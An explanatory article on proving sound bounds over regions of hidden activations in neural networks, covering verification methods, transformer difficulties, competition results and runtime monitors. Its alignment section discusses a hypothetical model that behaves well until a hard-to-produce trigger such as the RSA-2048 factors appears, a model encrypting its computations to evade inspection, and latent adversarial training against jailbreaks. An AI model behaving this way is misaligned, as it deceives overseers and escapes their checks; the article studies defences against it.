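# Sound bounds over regions of hidden activations in neural networks

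## What does it mean to bound a network over its hidden activations, and why do it?

Neural network verification means proving mathematically that a trained network behaves in a specified way on every input in a specified set. Unlike testing, which tries inputs one at a time, a proof covers the whole set. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) states the general problem as determining, for a network $F$, an input set $X$ and a property $P$, whether $P$ holds for every member of $X$. This problem is NP-hard in general, so the running time of every known method can grow explosively with network size.

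In the most studied case, each pixel of a correctly classified photograph can become lighter or darker by at most $\varepsilon$, and the question is whether any combination of these changes alters the label. In *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) express robustness to these changes as a margin, the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. If the smallest margin over all the altered images is above zero, the classifier labels all of them correctly.

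A proof over hidden activations starts further in. A network computes in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another, and the hidden activations are the numbers at some intermediate layer for a given input. Choose a layer and cut the network there. The lower part $f$ maps inputs to hidden activations, the upper part $g$ maps hidden activations to outputs, and the whole network is $g(f(x))$. Then choose an activation region $S$, a set of possible values for the hidden activations. It might be a box with a lower and an upper limit for each neuron, or a ball around the activations of one particular sentence. The claim to prove is

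$$\text{for every } h \in S,\quad g(h) \text{ satisfies the property,}$$

where the usual claim would be

$$\text{for every } x \in X,\quad g(f(x)) \text{ satisfies the property.}$$

The claim about $S$ does not refer to inputs, but it implies the claim about the inputs in $X$ if $S$ contains the activations of all of them. $S$ may also contain activations that no input produces, so the claim about $S$ can be false while the claim about inputs is true. The same set-up applies to a generative model, a network that turns a short list of numbers (a code) into an image or a text. In that case $g$ is the generator, perhaps followed by another network, and $S$ is a set of codes.

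### Attacks and sound bounds

Most work on the safety of neural networks searches for bad points, meaning points in an allowed region where the network does badly. Such a search is called an attack, and it usually follows gradients. Finding one bad point refutes a claim about all points in the region, but a failed attack doesn't prove the claim, because the search may have missed a bad point. A sound bound is a computed limit on how badly the network can do anywhere in the region. If the limit is low enough, it proves that the region contains no bad points, without checking each point.

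A very small example has all the possible outcomes in it. Let the hidden layer have two neurons with values $h_1$ and $h_2$, let $S$ be the square where both lie between 0 and 1, and let

$$g(h) = \max(0,\, h_1 - h_2) + \max(0,\, h_2 - h_1).$$

The largest output over $S$ is 1, at the corners (1, 0) and (0, 1). A gradient search that starts at (0.5, 0.4) climbs to (1, 0) and finds this maximum. A search that starts at a point with $h_1 = h_2$ stays there and returns 0, because the slope is zero under the usual convention for $\max(0, \cdot)$ at zero. An upper bound can be calculated from the range of the two differences. Both lie between −1 and 1, so each term is at most 1 and the sum is at most 2. This bound is sound but twice the true maximum, because the calculation does not account for the two terms being unable to both be large at the same point.

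The bound of 2 proves that the output stays below 2.5, and the attack that reached (1, 0) proves that it does not stay below 0.5. The output also stays below 1.5, but neither method can prove this. The bound is too loose, and the attack's failure to find an output above 1 doesn't show that none exists. A sound bound that is too loose to prove the desired property is vacuous, and much of the technical work in this field goes into avoiding vacuous bounds.

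The true worst case thus lies between the worst point an attack has found and the limit a verifier has proved. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) uses both to study sparse autoencoders and similar stand-in networks, which researchers fit to the layers of a language model to express its activations as human-readable features. The paper bounds how far a stand-in's output can differ from the values it should reproduce, over a region of hidden activations around a sentence. An attack gives a lower limit on the largest mismatch and a verifier gives an upper one. In GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, both limits rose towards the later layers. The rise in the lower limit shows that the stand-ins really are worse there, whereas a rise in the upper limit alone could have come from a loose verifier.

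### Why alignment researchers let the adversary inside the network

AI alignment researchers are interested in hidden activations because they worry about rare and catastrophic failures. The natural remedy is adversarial training, where an adversary searches for inputs that make the model behave badly and training then corrects the model on those inputs. In 2018 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano discussed the weakness of this remedy: however long the search runs, it may miss failures that later occur in deployment. His example was a model whose $N$th failure takes $2^N$ seconds to discover, so the fortieth takes about 35,000 years.

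*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, a 2019 post by the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, gives a sharper example, credited to Christiano. It uses RSA-2048, a very large product of two primes that nobody had publicly factored at the time. The example is a model that behaves well until its input contains the two factors, and behaves badly from then on. An adversary could understand this model perfectly and still be unable to produce an input that triggers the bad behaviour. Once somebody publishes the factors, the model will encounter them in use. Giving the adversary more computing time doesn't solve the problem, because producing the trigger is much harder than recognising it.

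Christiano considers how to prove that no attack on a model exists. The most literal certificate is a list of all inputs with a check beside each one, which is exponentially long. A proof system shortens the certificate by reasoning about a larger but simpler set that contains the inputs. The proof works only if nothing in this larger set is bad, so the adversary can effectively choose things that are not inputs at all, which makes its job easier. In certain proofs by linear programming (optimisation under linear constraints), for example, the adversary attacks an extrapolation of the model. Christiano therefore treats verification and adversarial training as parts of the same problem. Carefully enlarging the set of allowed attacks makes it tractable both to search for an attack and to prove that none exists, but the model must then withstand some attacks that could never occur.

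Ordinary verification methods already work like this. In *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope*, Kolter and Wong (2017) begin with small changes to the input, as in the image example. The set of activations that those changes can produce has a complicated shape, so they replace it with a convex set that contains it (a convex set contains the straight line between any two of its points). They then train the network to keep the worst-case loss over the convex set low. That worst case may come from activations that no permitted change to the input would produce. In proofs that start from a region $S$, we go a step further and choose the set of activations directly.

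Hubinger's post develops another way to relax the adversary's task, also from Christiano. Instead of a concrete input, the adversary supplies a description of a situation, which Hubinger calls a pseudo-input. For the RSA-2048 model, the adversary could write "an input that contains the factors" without knowing the factors. Pseudo-inputs must meet two conditions that can conflict. It must be easy for the adversary to find one on which the model behaves unacceptably, if any exist, and easy enough for a good model to behave acceptably on all of them. "An input that contains X" is therefore allowed, but "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone" is not, because it includes the failure being tested for, so no model could pass. Hubinger also proposes a softer version, in which the penalty for a pseudo-input depends on how likely the situation is to arise in use. Both versions require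 somebody to judge what the model would do in a situation that nobody can construct, and Hubinger concludes that the approach depends on tools for looking inside the model.

A vector of hidden activations can serve as a concrete pseudo-input. It stands for whatever inputs would produce it, without anyone having to find them, and one can determine what the model would do by running $g$ on it, with no need for judgement. Christiano had listed control over some of the model's internal computation among the ways to help an adversary, warning that the adversary must be able to reproduce any failure that could arise naturally but must not be so free that it can cause one trivially. *Latent Adversarial Training* (Jermyn, 2022) turned this idea into a training procedure with two parties, the Agent and the Surgeon. The Agent is the model being trained, which processes an input and reaches an internal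 state $s$. The Surgeon sees the input, the state and the output, and looks for an edit $\delta s$ such that the output computed from $s + \delta s$ scores badly. Training then adjusts the Agent's weights to do better under that edit. If a model fails only when its input contains the solution to a cryptographic puzzle, the Surgeon does not need the solution, because it can directly make the internal change that the solution would cause.

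Jermyn's proposal addresses the problem Christiano warned about by restricting what the Surgeon can change. If the aim is a language model that never outputs the word "kill", a Surgeon with access to the final layer can always win by raising that word's score, and the Agent learns nothing from losing. So Jermyn keeps the Surgeon away from the last few layers, suggests that it change no more than perhaps 10% of the activations in a layer, and limits the size of each change. Together, these restrictions on the search also describe an activation region, and anyone who wants to prove something about a model must also decide what belongs in $S$.

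Zeyu Qin, a commenter on Jermyn's post, thought that finding the right internal edit would be no easier than finding the right input. Jermyn also concedes that a model could encrypt its computations, leaving no convenient switch to find. A sound bound covers every harmful edit inside the region, including those that are hard to find, but neither a search nor a bound will help if the harmful state lies outside it.

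### The objective of latent adversarial training

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, write the method, LAT for short, in the same terms of a lower part $f$ and an upper part $g$. Let $\theta$ stand for the weights of both parts, $y$ for the desired output and $L$ for the loss, a number that is high when the output is bad. Ordinary adversarial training solves

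$$\min_\theta \sum_{i} \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \varepsilon} L\big(g(f(x_i + \delta_i)),\, y_i\big),$$

and latent adversarial training solves

$$\min_\theta \sum_{i} \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \varepsilon} L\big(g(f(x_i) + \delta_i),\, y_i\big).$$

The only difference is that $\delta$ perturbs the hidden activations instead of the input. For each training example $x_i$, the region $S$ is a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around $f(x_i)$, and the adversary may use any point in it. Casper and colleagues also clip the altered activations to the range of values in the current batch, to keep the attack out of irrelevant parts of the activation space. They use attacks on activations to prepare the model for failures that its developers have not foreseen, and in most of their tests this worked better than using attacks on inputs. They do not expect a real attacker to have access to the hidden layers.

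For language models, working with hidden activations instead of inputs also has a practical advantage. Hidden activations are continuous, so an attack can change them in small steps along a gradient, which it cannot do with text because text comes in discrete units.

Both formulas contain an exact maximum, which nobody computes. Casper and colleagues approximate it by projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly takes a step in the direction that raises the loss most steeply and moves the result back into the ball if it has left it. Practice has changed little since. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) uses LAT as one defence against jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's safety training. It limits $\delta$ to a maximum length of 6.0, applies the attack at the embedding layer (where the text first becomes numbers) and at layers 8, 16 and 24, and searches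 for $\delta$ with 16 steps of PGD. The loss rewards the adversary for making a harmful answer more likely and the harmless one less likely. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) uses LAT on statements about personality, with an adversary that pushes the model to agree with undesirable ones.

The loss that PGD finds is at or below the true maximum, so training minimizes a lower bound on the inner maximum in the formula. A model can therefore finish training with a low loss against 16 steps of PGD while a harmful $\delta$ remains inside the ball. Ruling this out requires an upper bound on the inner maximum, that is, a sound bound on $g$ over the ball. Training could then minimize this upper bound, and the finished model would come with a certificate.

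### Motives from verification practice

Engineers who verify networks turned to hidden activations for a different reason. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2019) studies a network developed by Audi that takes a camera image and computes the next point on the road for an autonomous car to steer towards. They wanted to prove that the network never suggests steering sharply left when the road bends sharply right. A proof about inputs would need the set of all images in which the road bends right, and nobody can describe that set as constraints on pixel values. Near the output, the network has reduced the image to a few numbers relevant to steering, and a condition such as "the road bends right" is easier to express in terms of those numbers.

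The other motive is to make the problem smaller. Images can have millions of pixels and networks many layers, and Cheng and colleagues judged that no formal analysis of the time could handle this. A proof that starts close to the output only has to cover the last layers. Li and colleagues cut their networks for the same reason, since the specialised optimisation hardware they have in mind can hold only a small problem. A fast method first computes a box that contains every activation the permitted inputs can produce at the cut. The expensive method then looks for the smallest margin over that box, using only the layers after the cut. The result is still sound but no longer complete, so a true property may go unproved because of a point in the box that no permitted input reaches.

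Size is an especially serious problem for language models. Ladner and Althoff would prefer to start from a set of paraphrases and carry it through the whole model, but verifiers do not yet scale that far. They therefore build a separate region at each layer, the smallest convex set containing the paraphrases' activations there, and start each proof from that region.

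## How is a sound bound over an activation region computed?

A verifier starts from the activation region $S$ and works through the upper part $g$ one layer at a time. After each layer, it replaces the set of reachable values with an enclosure, a simpler set that contains them all, much as Kolter and Wong do with their convex set. If every point in the last enclosure satisfies the property, so does the output of $g$ at every point of $S$. The methods differ mainly in the shape of the enclosure, which determines how much computation they need and how loose the bound becomes.

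### Interval bound propagation

The cheapest enclosure is a box. Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes a lower and an upper limit for every neuron and keeps nothing else. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, describe each box by its centre $c$ and its radius $r$, which lists half the width in each direction. A linear layer $h \mapsto Wh + b$ turns this box into another with

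$$\text{centre } Wc + b \quad\text{and}\quad \text{radius } |W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ is the weight matrix with all minus signs removed. The radius follows from looking at one neuron. It adds up terms $W_{ij}h_j$, and since $h_j$ can move at most $r_j$ away from $c_j$, each term can move at most $|W_{ij}|\,r_j$.

The verifier then applies the activation function to the lower and upper limits. This gives the new limits if the function never decreases as its input grows, which is true of the most common one, $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, and of tanh and the sigmoid. The verifier repeats these two steps up to the output, which takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

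A small example shows what a box loses. Let $S$ be the square where $h_1$ and $h_2$ both lie between 0 and 1, and let

$$y = \text{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2) - h_1.$$

The sum $h_1 + h_2$ is never negative here, so the ReLU changes nothing, $y$ equals $h_2$, and the true range is $[0, 1]$. IBP computes the range $[0, 2]$ for $h_1 + h_2$, which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and then subtracts $h_1$, which lies in $[0, 1]$, to get $[0 - 1,\ 2 - 0] = [-1, 2]$. For $y$ to reach 2, $h_1$ would have to be 1 in the sum and 0 in the subtraction. IBP allows this because its limits don't record that $h_1$ occurs twice. The same thing happens at every skip connection, where a network adds a layer's input back to its output, and transformers have two skip connections in each block.

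Some of the loss is easy to avoid. To show that a classifier prefers the correct class to a wrong one, Gowal and colleagues use the fact that both scores are linear functions of the same last hidden layer. They subtract the weights first and bound the single combined score, so that whatever the two scores have in common cancels. This avoids the loss from bounding each score separately and subtracting the correct class's lower limit from the wrong class's upper limit. It only helps at the last layer, and IBP bounds remain weak for most networks not trained with IBP in mind.

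### Linear relaxation

Linear relaxation bounds each neuron above and below by linear functions of the previous layer, rather than by two numbers as IBP does, so terms that occur twice can cancel. In the example, $y = h_1 + h_2 - h_1$ simplifies to $h_2$, which gives the exact range $[0, 1]$.

A ReLU needs an approximation only if its input can have either sign. Let $l$ and $u$ be the lower and upper limits of the input $z$. If $l \ge 0$, the ReLU returns $z$, and if $u \le 0$, it returns 0, so in both cases it is already linear. When $l < 0 < u$, its graph has a kink at zero. The straight line joining its two ends lies above the graph, and a line through the origin with a slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 lies below it:

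$$\alpha z \;\le\; \text{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}.$$

To see the effect, widen the region so that $h_1$ runs from −1 to 1, with $h_2$ still between 0 and 1. Now $y$ equals the larger of $-h_1$ and $h_2$. Its true range is still $[0, 1]$, but IBP gives $[-1, 3]$. The input to the ReLU lies between −1 and 2, so the upper line is $\tfrac{2}{3}(z + 1)$, and

$$y \;\le\; \tfrac{2}{3}(h_1 + h_2 + 1) - h_1 \;=\; \tfrac{2}{3} - \tfrac{1}{3}h_1 + \tfrac{2}{3}h_2 \;\le\; \tfrac{5}{3}.$$

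The lower bound depends on $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 1$ it is $y \ge h_2 \ge 0$, which is exact, and with $\alpha = 0$ it is $y \ge -h_1 \ge -1$. The verifier can use any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, since all of them are sound. A common rule, described by Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, picks whichever of 0 and 1 leaves the smaller area between the two lines. That means $\alpha = 1$ when $u$ is larger than $|l|$, as it is here. A slower alternative adjusts the slopes of all the neurons by gradient steps to improve the final bound. Each setting gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop at any step.

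In a deeper network, the verifier usually works backwards from the output, as described in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026). To find an upper bound, it writes the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer, then replaces each neuron that has a positive weight by its upper line and each neuron that has a negative weight by its lower line. This gives a weighted sum of the layer before, and the verifier repeats the substitution until it reaches the cut. The result is a single linear formula $a \cdot h + d$ that is at least as large as the output everywhere in $S$. Its maximum over a box is $a \cdot c + |a| \cdot r + d$, and over a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around $c$ it is $a \cdot c + \varepsilon\|a\| + d$.

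The formula for the ball is useful because latent adversarial training limits the length of the perturbation $\delta$, so the allowed perturbations form a ball. IBP would first have to enclose this ball in a box, and in a layer with 4,096 neurons the corners of that box are 64 times as far from the centre as the surface of the ball.

### Zonotopes

A zonotope is another way to keep track of how neurons vary together. Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2025), in *Out of the Shadows*, define it by a centre $c$ and a matrix $G$ whose columns are directions:

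$$\{\, c + G\beta \;:\; \text{every } \beta_i \text{ lies between } -1 \text{ and } 1 \,\}.$$

A linear layer turns $c$ into $Wc + b$ and $G$ into $WG$, with no loss. The factors $\beta_i$ stay the same from layer to layer, which preserves the dependence between neurons that share a factor. In the first example, $h_1 = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\beta_1$ and $h_2 = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\beta_2$. The factor $\beta_1$ cancels from $y$, leaving $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\beta_2$, which gives the exact range.

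A ReLU whose input can have either sign adds an error. The zonotope method replaces it by one sloping line plus a new factor, which stands for the unknown distance from that line. In the widened example this gives

$$\text{ReLU}(z) = \tfrac{2}{3}z + \tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{1}{3}\beta_3,$$

and the range of $y$ comes out as $[-\tfrac13, \tfrac53]$. The upper limit matches that of linear relaxation. The lower one is slightly worse, because the zonotope's upper and lower lines must be parallel. In return, the method consists almost entirely of matrix multiplications, which graphics processors (GPUs) do quickly.

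Koller and colleagues call the space of the factors $\beta$ a "latent space", a phrase that means something different in latent adversarial training. They picture a zonotope as the shadow of a cube with one dimension per factor. Each layer changes the shadow but not the cube, so the input set, the hidden sets and the output set are all shadows of the same cube. A hidden activation is a point in one of these shadows. Their proofs start from ordinary network inputs.

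### Branch and bound

When a bound is too loose to decide whether the property holds, the verifier can use branch and bound, which splits the region and bounds each piece separately. The bounds have smaller errors on narrower pieces. If the bound proves the property on a piece, that piece is finished, and if an attack finds a violation anywhere in the region, the property is false. Otherwise, the verifier splits the undecided pieces again.

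How much a cut tightens the bound depends on where it falls. In the widened example, the bound of $\tfrac53$ is too loose to prove $y \le 1$. Cutting the box at $h_1 = 0$ lowers the upper bound only to $\tfrac32$. Cutting it at $h_1 + h_2 = 0$ proves $y \le 1$, because the ReLU is then linear on each side. We get $y = h_2$ where the sum is positive and $y = -h_1$ where it is negative, and neither exceeds 1. The condition that defines a piece can tighten the bound further. On the side where $h_1 + h_2 \le 0$, for example, it gives $y = -h_1 \ge h_2 \ge 0$. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, builds such conditions into its linear bounds.

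| Method | $h_1$ from 0 to 1 | $h_1$ from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| True range of $y$ | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| IBP | [−1, 2] | [−1, 3] |
| Zonotope | [0, 1] | [−1/3, 5/3] |
| Linear relaxation | [0, 1] | [0, 5/3] |
| Linear relaxation, split at $h_1 + h_2 = 0$ | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |

For a ReLU network, splitting the region enough times always gives an answer, because the network is linear once the sign of every ReLU's input is known. But $n$ ReLUs whose input signs are unknown can produce $2^n$ pieces.

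Koller and colleagues reduce the number of pieces by first discarding parts of the region already known to be safe. In the widened example, suppose $y \ge 1.5$ is unsafe. The zonotope gives $y = \tfrac23 + \tfrac13(-\beta_1 + \beta_2 + \beta_3)$, and $\beta_3$ is at most 1, so an unsafe point must have $\beta_2 - \beta_1 \ge 1.5$. This leaves one corner, where $h_1$ is at most −0.5 and $h_2$ is at least 0.75. Recomputing the bound over this corner gives $y \le \tfrac76$, which is below 1.5, so the proof is complete without splitting.

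### What changes when the proof starts in the middle

None of these methods requires the starting set to consist of inputs, so existing verifiers can run on $g$ alone. This helps because the proof passes through fewer layers, and each layer's bounds are computed from limits that earlier layers have already loosened. The advantage disappears if $S$ was computed by propagating a set of inputs through $f$, because $S$ then already includes the errors made in $f$.

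Limits on the region are harder to set for hidden activations than for images. Pixel values range from black to white, and a verifier can cut the region off at those limits. A hidden neuron that follows a ReLU cannot be negative but has no upper limit, and many hidden neurons have no limit on either side, so someone has to choose the missing limits.

The cut also removes the links between neurons that $f$ creates. Suppose that $f$ computes $h_1$ and $h_2$ from the same quantity, so that they are always equal, and that $g$ returns the distance $|h_1 - h_2|$. The network's output is then always 0. But if $S$ is the full square, it contains the point (1, 0), where $g$ returns 1, so no verifier can prove a bound below 1. Splitting $S$ does not help, because some piece still contains that point. Better algorithms can therefore remove only the looseness that comes from the enclosures, not from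 the region itself. A zonotope can encode the link by giving both neurons the same factor, $h_1 = h_2 = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\beta_1$, and the bound is then exactly 0.

### Why transformers are harder

A ReLU depends on one number and has two straight pieces, but a transformer's attention layers multiply pairs of numbers that both vary over the region. Each attention score is a sum of products between the entries of a "query" and a "key", and the layer then multiplies the resulting weights by "values". The queries, keys and values all depend on the hidden activations.

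Suppose that $x$ lies between $l_x$ and $u_x$, and $y$ between $l_y$ and $u_y$. Since $x - l_x$ and $y - l_y$ are never negative, neither is their product, and multiplying out gives a linear lower bound:

$$xy \;\ge\; l_y x + l_x y - l_x l_y.$$

The opposite corner of the box gives another lower bound, $xy \ge u_y x + u_x y - u_x u_y$, and similar arguments give two upper bounds. Huang and colleagues show that the average gap between $xy$ and the best linear bound is the product of the two half-widths. Doubling both widths therefore quadruples the error, whereas doubling the width of a ReLU's input interval only doubles its error. A single attention score can accumulate dozens of these product errors.

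An earlier standard method always used the same plane of the two. Liu and colleagues and Huang and colleagues found that any mixture of the two planes is also sound, and they tune the mixture for each proof by gradient steps, as with the slope $\alpha$. Huang and colleagues, who also tried another family of planes, could verify 85% of the cases on which existing methods had failed. Liu and colleagues measured how far one word's embedding, the vector that represents it, could move without changing a sentiment classifier's prediction. With one layer, their bounds were about as good as the earlier method's. With six layers, they could certify changes up to 3.6 times as large, which suggests how much error the older planes accumulate with depth. Their method was slower, averaging 974 seconds per search on one set of six-layer models, compared with 11 for the earlier method.

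Softmax, which turns attention scores into weights, divides the exponential of one score by the sum of the exponentials of all of them, so that score appears in both the numerator and the denominator. With two scores, each between −1 and 1, the true maximum of a weight is 0.88. Interval arithmetic that bounds the numerator and the denominator separately gives an upper bound of 3.69, although a weight can never exceed 1. Rewriting the weight as $1/(1 + e^{s_2 - s_1})$ removes the repetition and recovers 0.88, but with more than two scores the bound is still somewhat loose. The exponential is also curved everywhere, so no finite number of splits makes it linear.

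Layer normalisation subtracts the average of a layer's activations from each one and divides by their standard deviation. The subtraction is linear and causes no difficulty, but the division is a problem if the region contains points where all the activations are nearly equal, because the standard deviation there is close to zero. Implementations add a small constant, commonly $10^{-5}$, to the variance to avoid dividing by zero, but this still allows the layer to magnify differences about 316 times. A bound that allows for this factor across the whole region is likely to be vacuous. Researchers often avoid the problem by changing the network. The six-layer models of Liu and colleagues, for example, leave out the division.

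### What current verifiers can handle

The best evidence of what general verifiers can handle comes from VNN-COMP, an annual competition whose organisers run every tool on the same problems with hardware of equal cost. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) ranks 13 tools. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Like the other top tools, it combines linear relaxation on GPUs with branch and bound.

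One benchmark in the competition, safeNLP, consists of proofs over activation regions. A language model turns sentences into vectors, and a small classifier with 128 hidden neurons sorts the vectors into two classes. Each region is the smallest box, in 30 dimensions, around the vectors of one sentence and its reworded or misspelt versions. The task is to prove that the classifier puts the whole box in the right class. Two tools settled all 1,080 problems, proving 418 and finding a misclassified vector in the other 662. A deliberately basic tool, which runs a gradient attack and then linear relaxation without splitting, also refuted 662 but proved only 161, so most of the proofs required branch and bound. The misclassified vectors need not correspond to any sentence.

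A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, although some allow a change to only a single pixel. It proved only 123 of 200 properties of two vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters each. These transformers have two or three layers, and the benchmark's designers had replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation, which is linear after training because it uses fixed averages. They had also removed the cases that a simple linear method could prove, so the success rate on unselected images would be higher.

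Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 of the transformer properties. This result calls for caution because the designers had also removed every case in which a strong attack found a counterexample, so a tool that always answered "proved" would have lost no points. Elsewhere in the main track, the organisers penalised ACT ten times for wrong answers or missing counterexamples.

α,β-CROWN also received one penalty, on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples. Even when a bound is mathematically sound, the program that computes it may contain mistakes. Ladner and colleagues add that many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, while real networks round their numbers. They hope eventually to require each tool to output a proof that others can check. Some work on language models relies partly on testing instead. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies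 zonotopes to GPT-2 and a smaller model, with a safety multiplier. Raising the multiplier from 1.5 to 2 left no unsound results among 450 test cases.

Memory also limits the size of the networks that can be bounded. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) point out that standard implementations of IBP and linear relaxation must keep all the weights and bound coefficients on one GPU. They adapt methods for training large models to spread these across several GPUs. This makes room for larger networks but does not tighten the bounds.

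## What does a bound over activations prove about real inputs?

A proof over an activation region $S$ carries over to a set of inputs $X$ only if $S$ contains the activations of all of them:

$$f(x) \in S \quad \text{for every } x \in X.$$

A bound proved over a region $S$ of activations covers a real input only if that input's activations lie in $S$. This requirement is called the containment condition. The network may perform well or badly on inputs that don't meet it.

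How sure we can be of containment depends on where $S$ comes from. Suppose that $f$ multiplies its input by 3 and the inputs of interest lie between 0 and 1. A verifier can prove that the hidden value lies between 0 and 3. A proof about $g$ over this interval then holds for all of these inputs, with no further condition.

An engineer who cannot analyse $f$ might run it on recorded inputs instead. If these inputs range from 0.1 to 0.8, the hidden values range from 0.3 to 2.4, and a proof over that interval doesn't cover the input 0.9, whose hidden value is 2.7. The engineer can still use the proof by adding a runtime monitor, which checks every new activation during operation and raises a warning when one leaves the interval. The proof applies as long as the monitor raises no warning.

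A researcher might also take the activation of a single input, say 1.5, and prove something over a ball of radius 0.5 around it. With an $f$ this simple, we can work out that the inputs between 1/3 and 2/3 land in the ball. For a deep network, we don't know which inputs do unless we also bound $f$, so the result concerns $g$ alone. Latent adversarial training uses balls of this kind. A certificate over one of them would show that the model withstands every edit of limited size to the activations of one training prompt. It would also cover any other prompt whose activations land in the ball, but it can't be used to predict whether those of a paraphrase or a new jailbreak will.

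### A conditional proof for a steering network

The Audi steering network is the clearest example of a proof that depends on a monitor. Cheng and colleagues wanted to prove that the network never steers left when the road bends right, which required a formal definition of "the road bends right". They trained a small detector network that reads the hidden activations at a layer close to the steering network's output and outputs yes or no. People label the training images, and the detector must classify all of them correctly. The verifier then searches for an activation vector that makes the detector output yes and the rest of the steering network produce a dangerous command. If no such vector exists, the steering network never produces that command when the detector outputs yes. Because the detector and the rest of the steering network take the same vector as input, the verifier can skip the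 steering network's earlier layers.

The paper's two lemmas differ in which set of vectors the verifier searches. In the first, it searches all vectors with the same number of entries as the activations. This set necessarily contains the activations of every image, but it is far too large for most proofs to succeed. The second lemma allows any smaller set that provably contains the activations of every image. A verifier can compute such a set by propagating the full range of pixel values through $f$.

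Even this set was too large. Attempts at a proof that started from all possible pixel values always produced counterexamples, such as images without texture, which experts rejected as too far from anything a car would encounter. Cheng and colleagues therefore built a smaller region from the activations of their training images, taken on a stretch of the German A9 motorway in varying weather and lanes. If a neuron's values on these images range from −0.1 to 0.6, those become its limits. They accept a proof over this region only if a monitor warns whenever an activation leaves it. They concede that the region may miss activations that some images produce, but they see an advantage in leaving out unstructured inputs such as noise.

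A box given by each neuron's minimum and maximum was often too coarse, because it ignores how neurons vary together. In some cases they also recorded the smallest and largest difference between each neuron and the next one in the layer. In the earlier example of two neurons that are always equal, the recorded difference is always 0, and adding it as a constraint lowers the bound on $|h_1 - h_2|$ from 1 to 0. A layer of $d$ neurons needs only $d - 1$ of these constraints, and a monitor can check them quickly on a GPU. Neurons far apart in the layer are still only loosely constrained relative to each other, because the permitted differences between neighbors add up.

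The layers after the cut contained only ReLUs and batch normalisation, so an exact solver could handle them. Under the stated condition, the solver proved that the network never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends right, but it could not prove that the network never suggests steering straight ahead on such a road. The authors suspect that the main cause is the network itself rather than the method.

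They also failed to train a detector for some conditions. The one for vehicles in the neighbouring lanes did little better than chance. A network that reduces an image to a steering command discards information that doesn't affect the command, so late layers may no longer hold what the detector needs. Cutting the network earlier might recover it, but the proof would be longer because it would have to cover more layers.

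The detector is a weak point even when training succeeds, because the proof assumes that the detector is right about every image, including those outside its training data. If the road bends right and the detector outputs "no", the proof does not cover that image. Cheng and colleagues call the probability that an image is missed in this way $\gamma$, and claim only that their result holds with probability $1 - \gamma$. If the road bends right in 10% of images and the detector misses 5% of these, $\gamma$ is 0.5%. This figure applies only while the mix of images the car encounters stays the same.

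Later work has looked for other ways to state such conditions. In *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (2024), Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues link a vision model's hidden activations to those of CLIP, a model that relates images to text, and check properties expressed in everyday concepts. This avoids a separate detector for each condition, but the result depends on how faithful the link is. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) still calls formal specifications over learned representations an open challenge.

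With the proof, engineers know before the car drives that this failure cannot occur while activations stay in the region. The car could instead run both the detector and the steering network on each image and compare their answers, which would catch every violation that the proof rules out, with fewer warnings than a monitor gives. The monitor is also useful without a proof, as Cheng and colleagues point out. An activation outside the recorded range suggests that the training data were incomplete or that the car has left the conditions it was designed for, and the detector is also least reliable in these situations.

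### Better monitors and their limits

A monitor that warns too often is useless on the road, but one that accepts nearly everything requires a proof over a region so large that the proof will probably fail. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, faced a similar trade-off before anyone had combined monitors with proofs. For each class, they recorded the on/off patterns of neurons in a late layer for correctly classified training images. Their monitor warns when a new image's pattern differs from every recorded pattern in more than a chosen number of neurons.

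On handwritten digits, a monitor that required an exact match flagged 7.66% of images, and the network had misclassified 10.7% of these. When the monitor allowed two neurons to differ, it flagged only 0.6% of images, of which 31.7% were misclassified. The network misclassified 1.19% of all images, so although the looser monitor's warnings were more informative, it caught only about one error in six, compared with about two in three for the exact-match monitor. Without a proof, the absence of a warning shows only that an input resembles the training data, and the network can still misclassify it.

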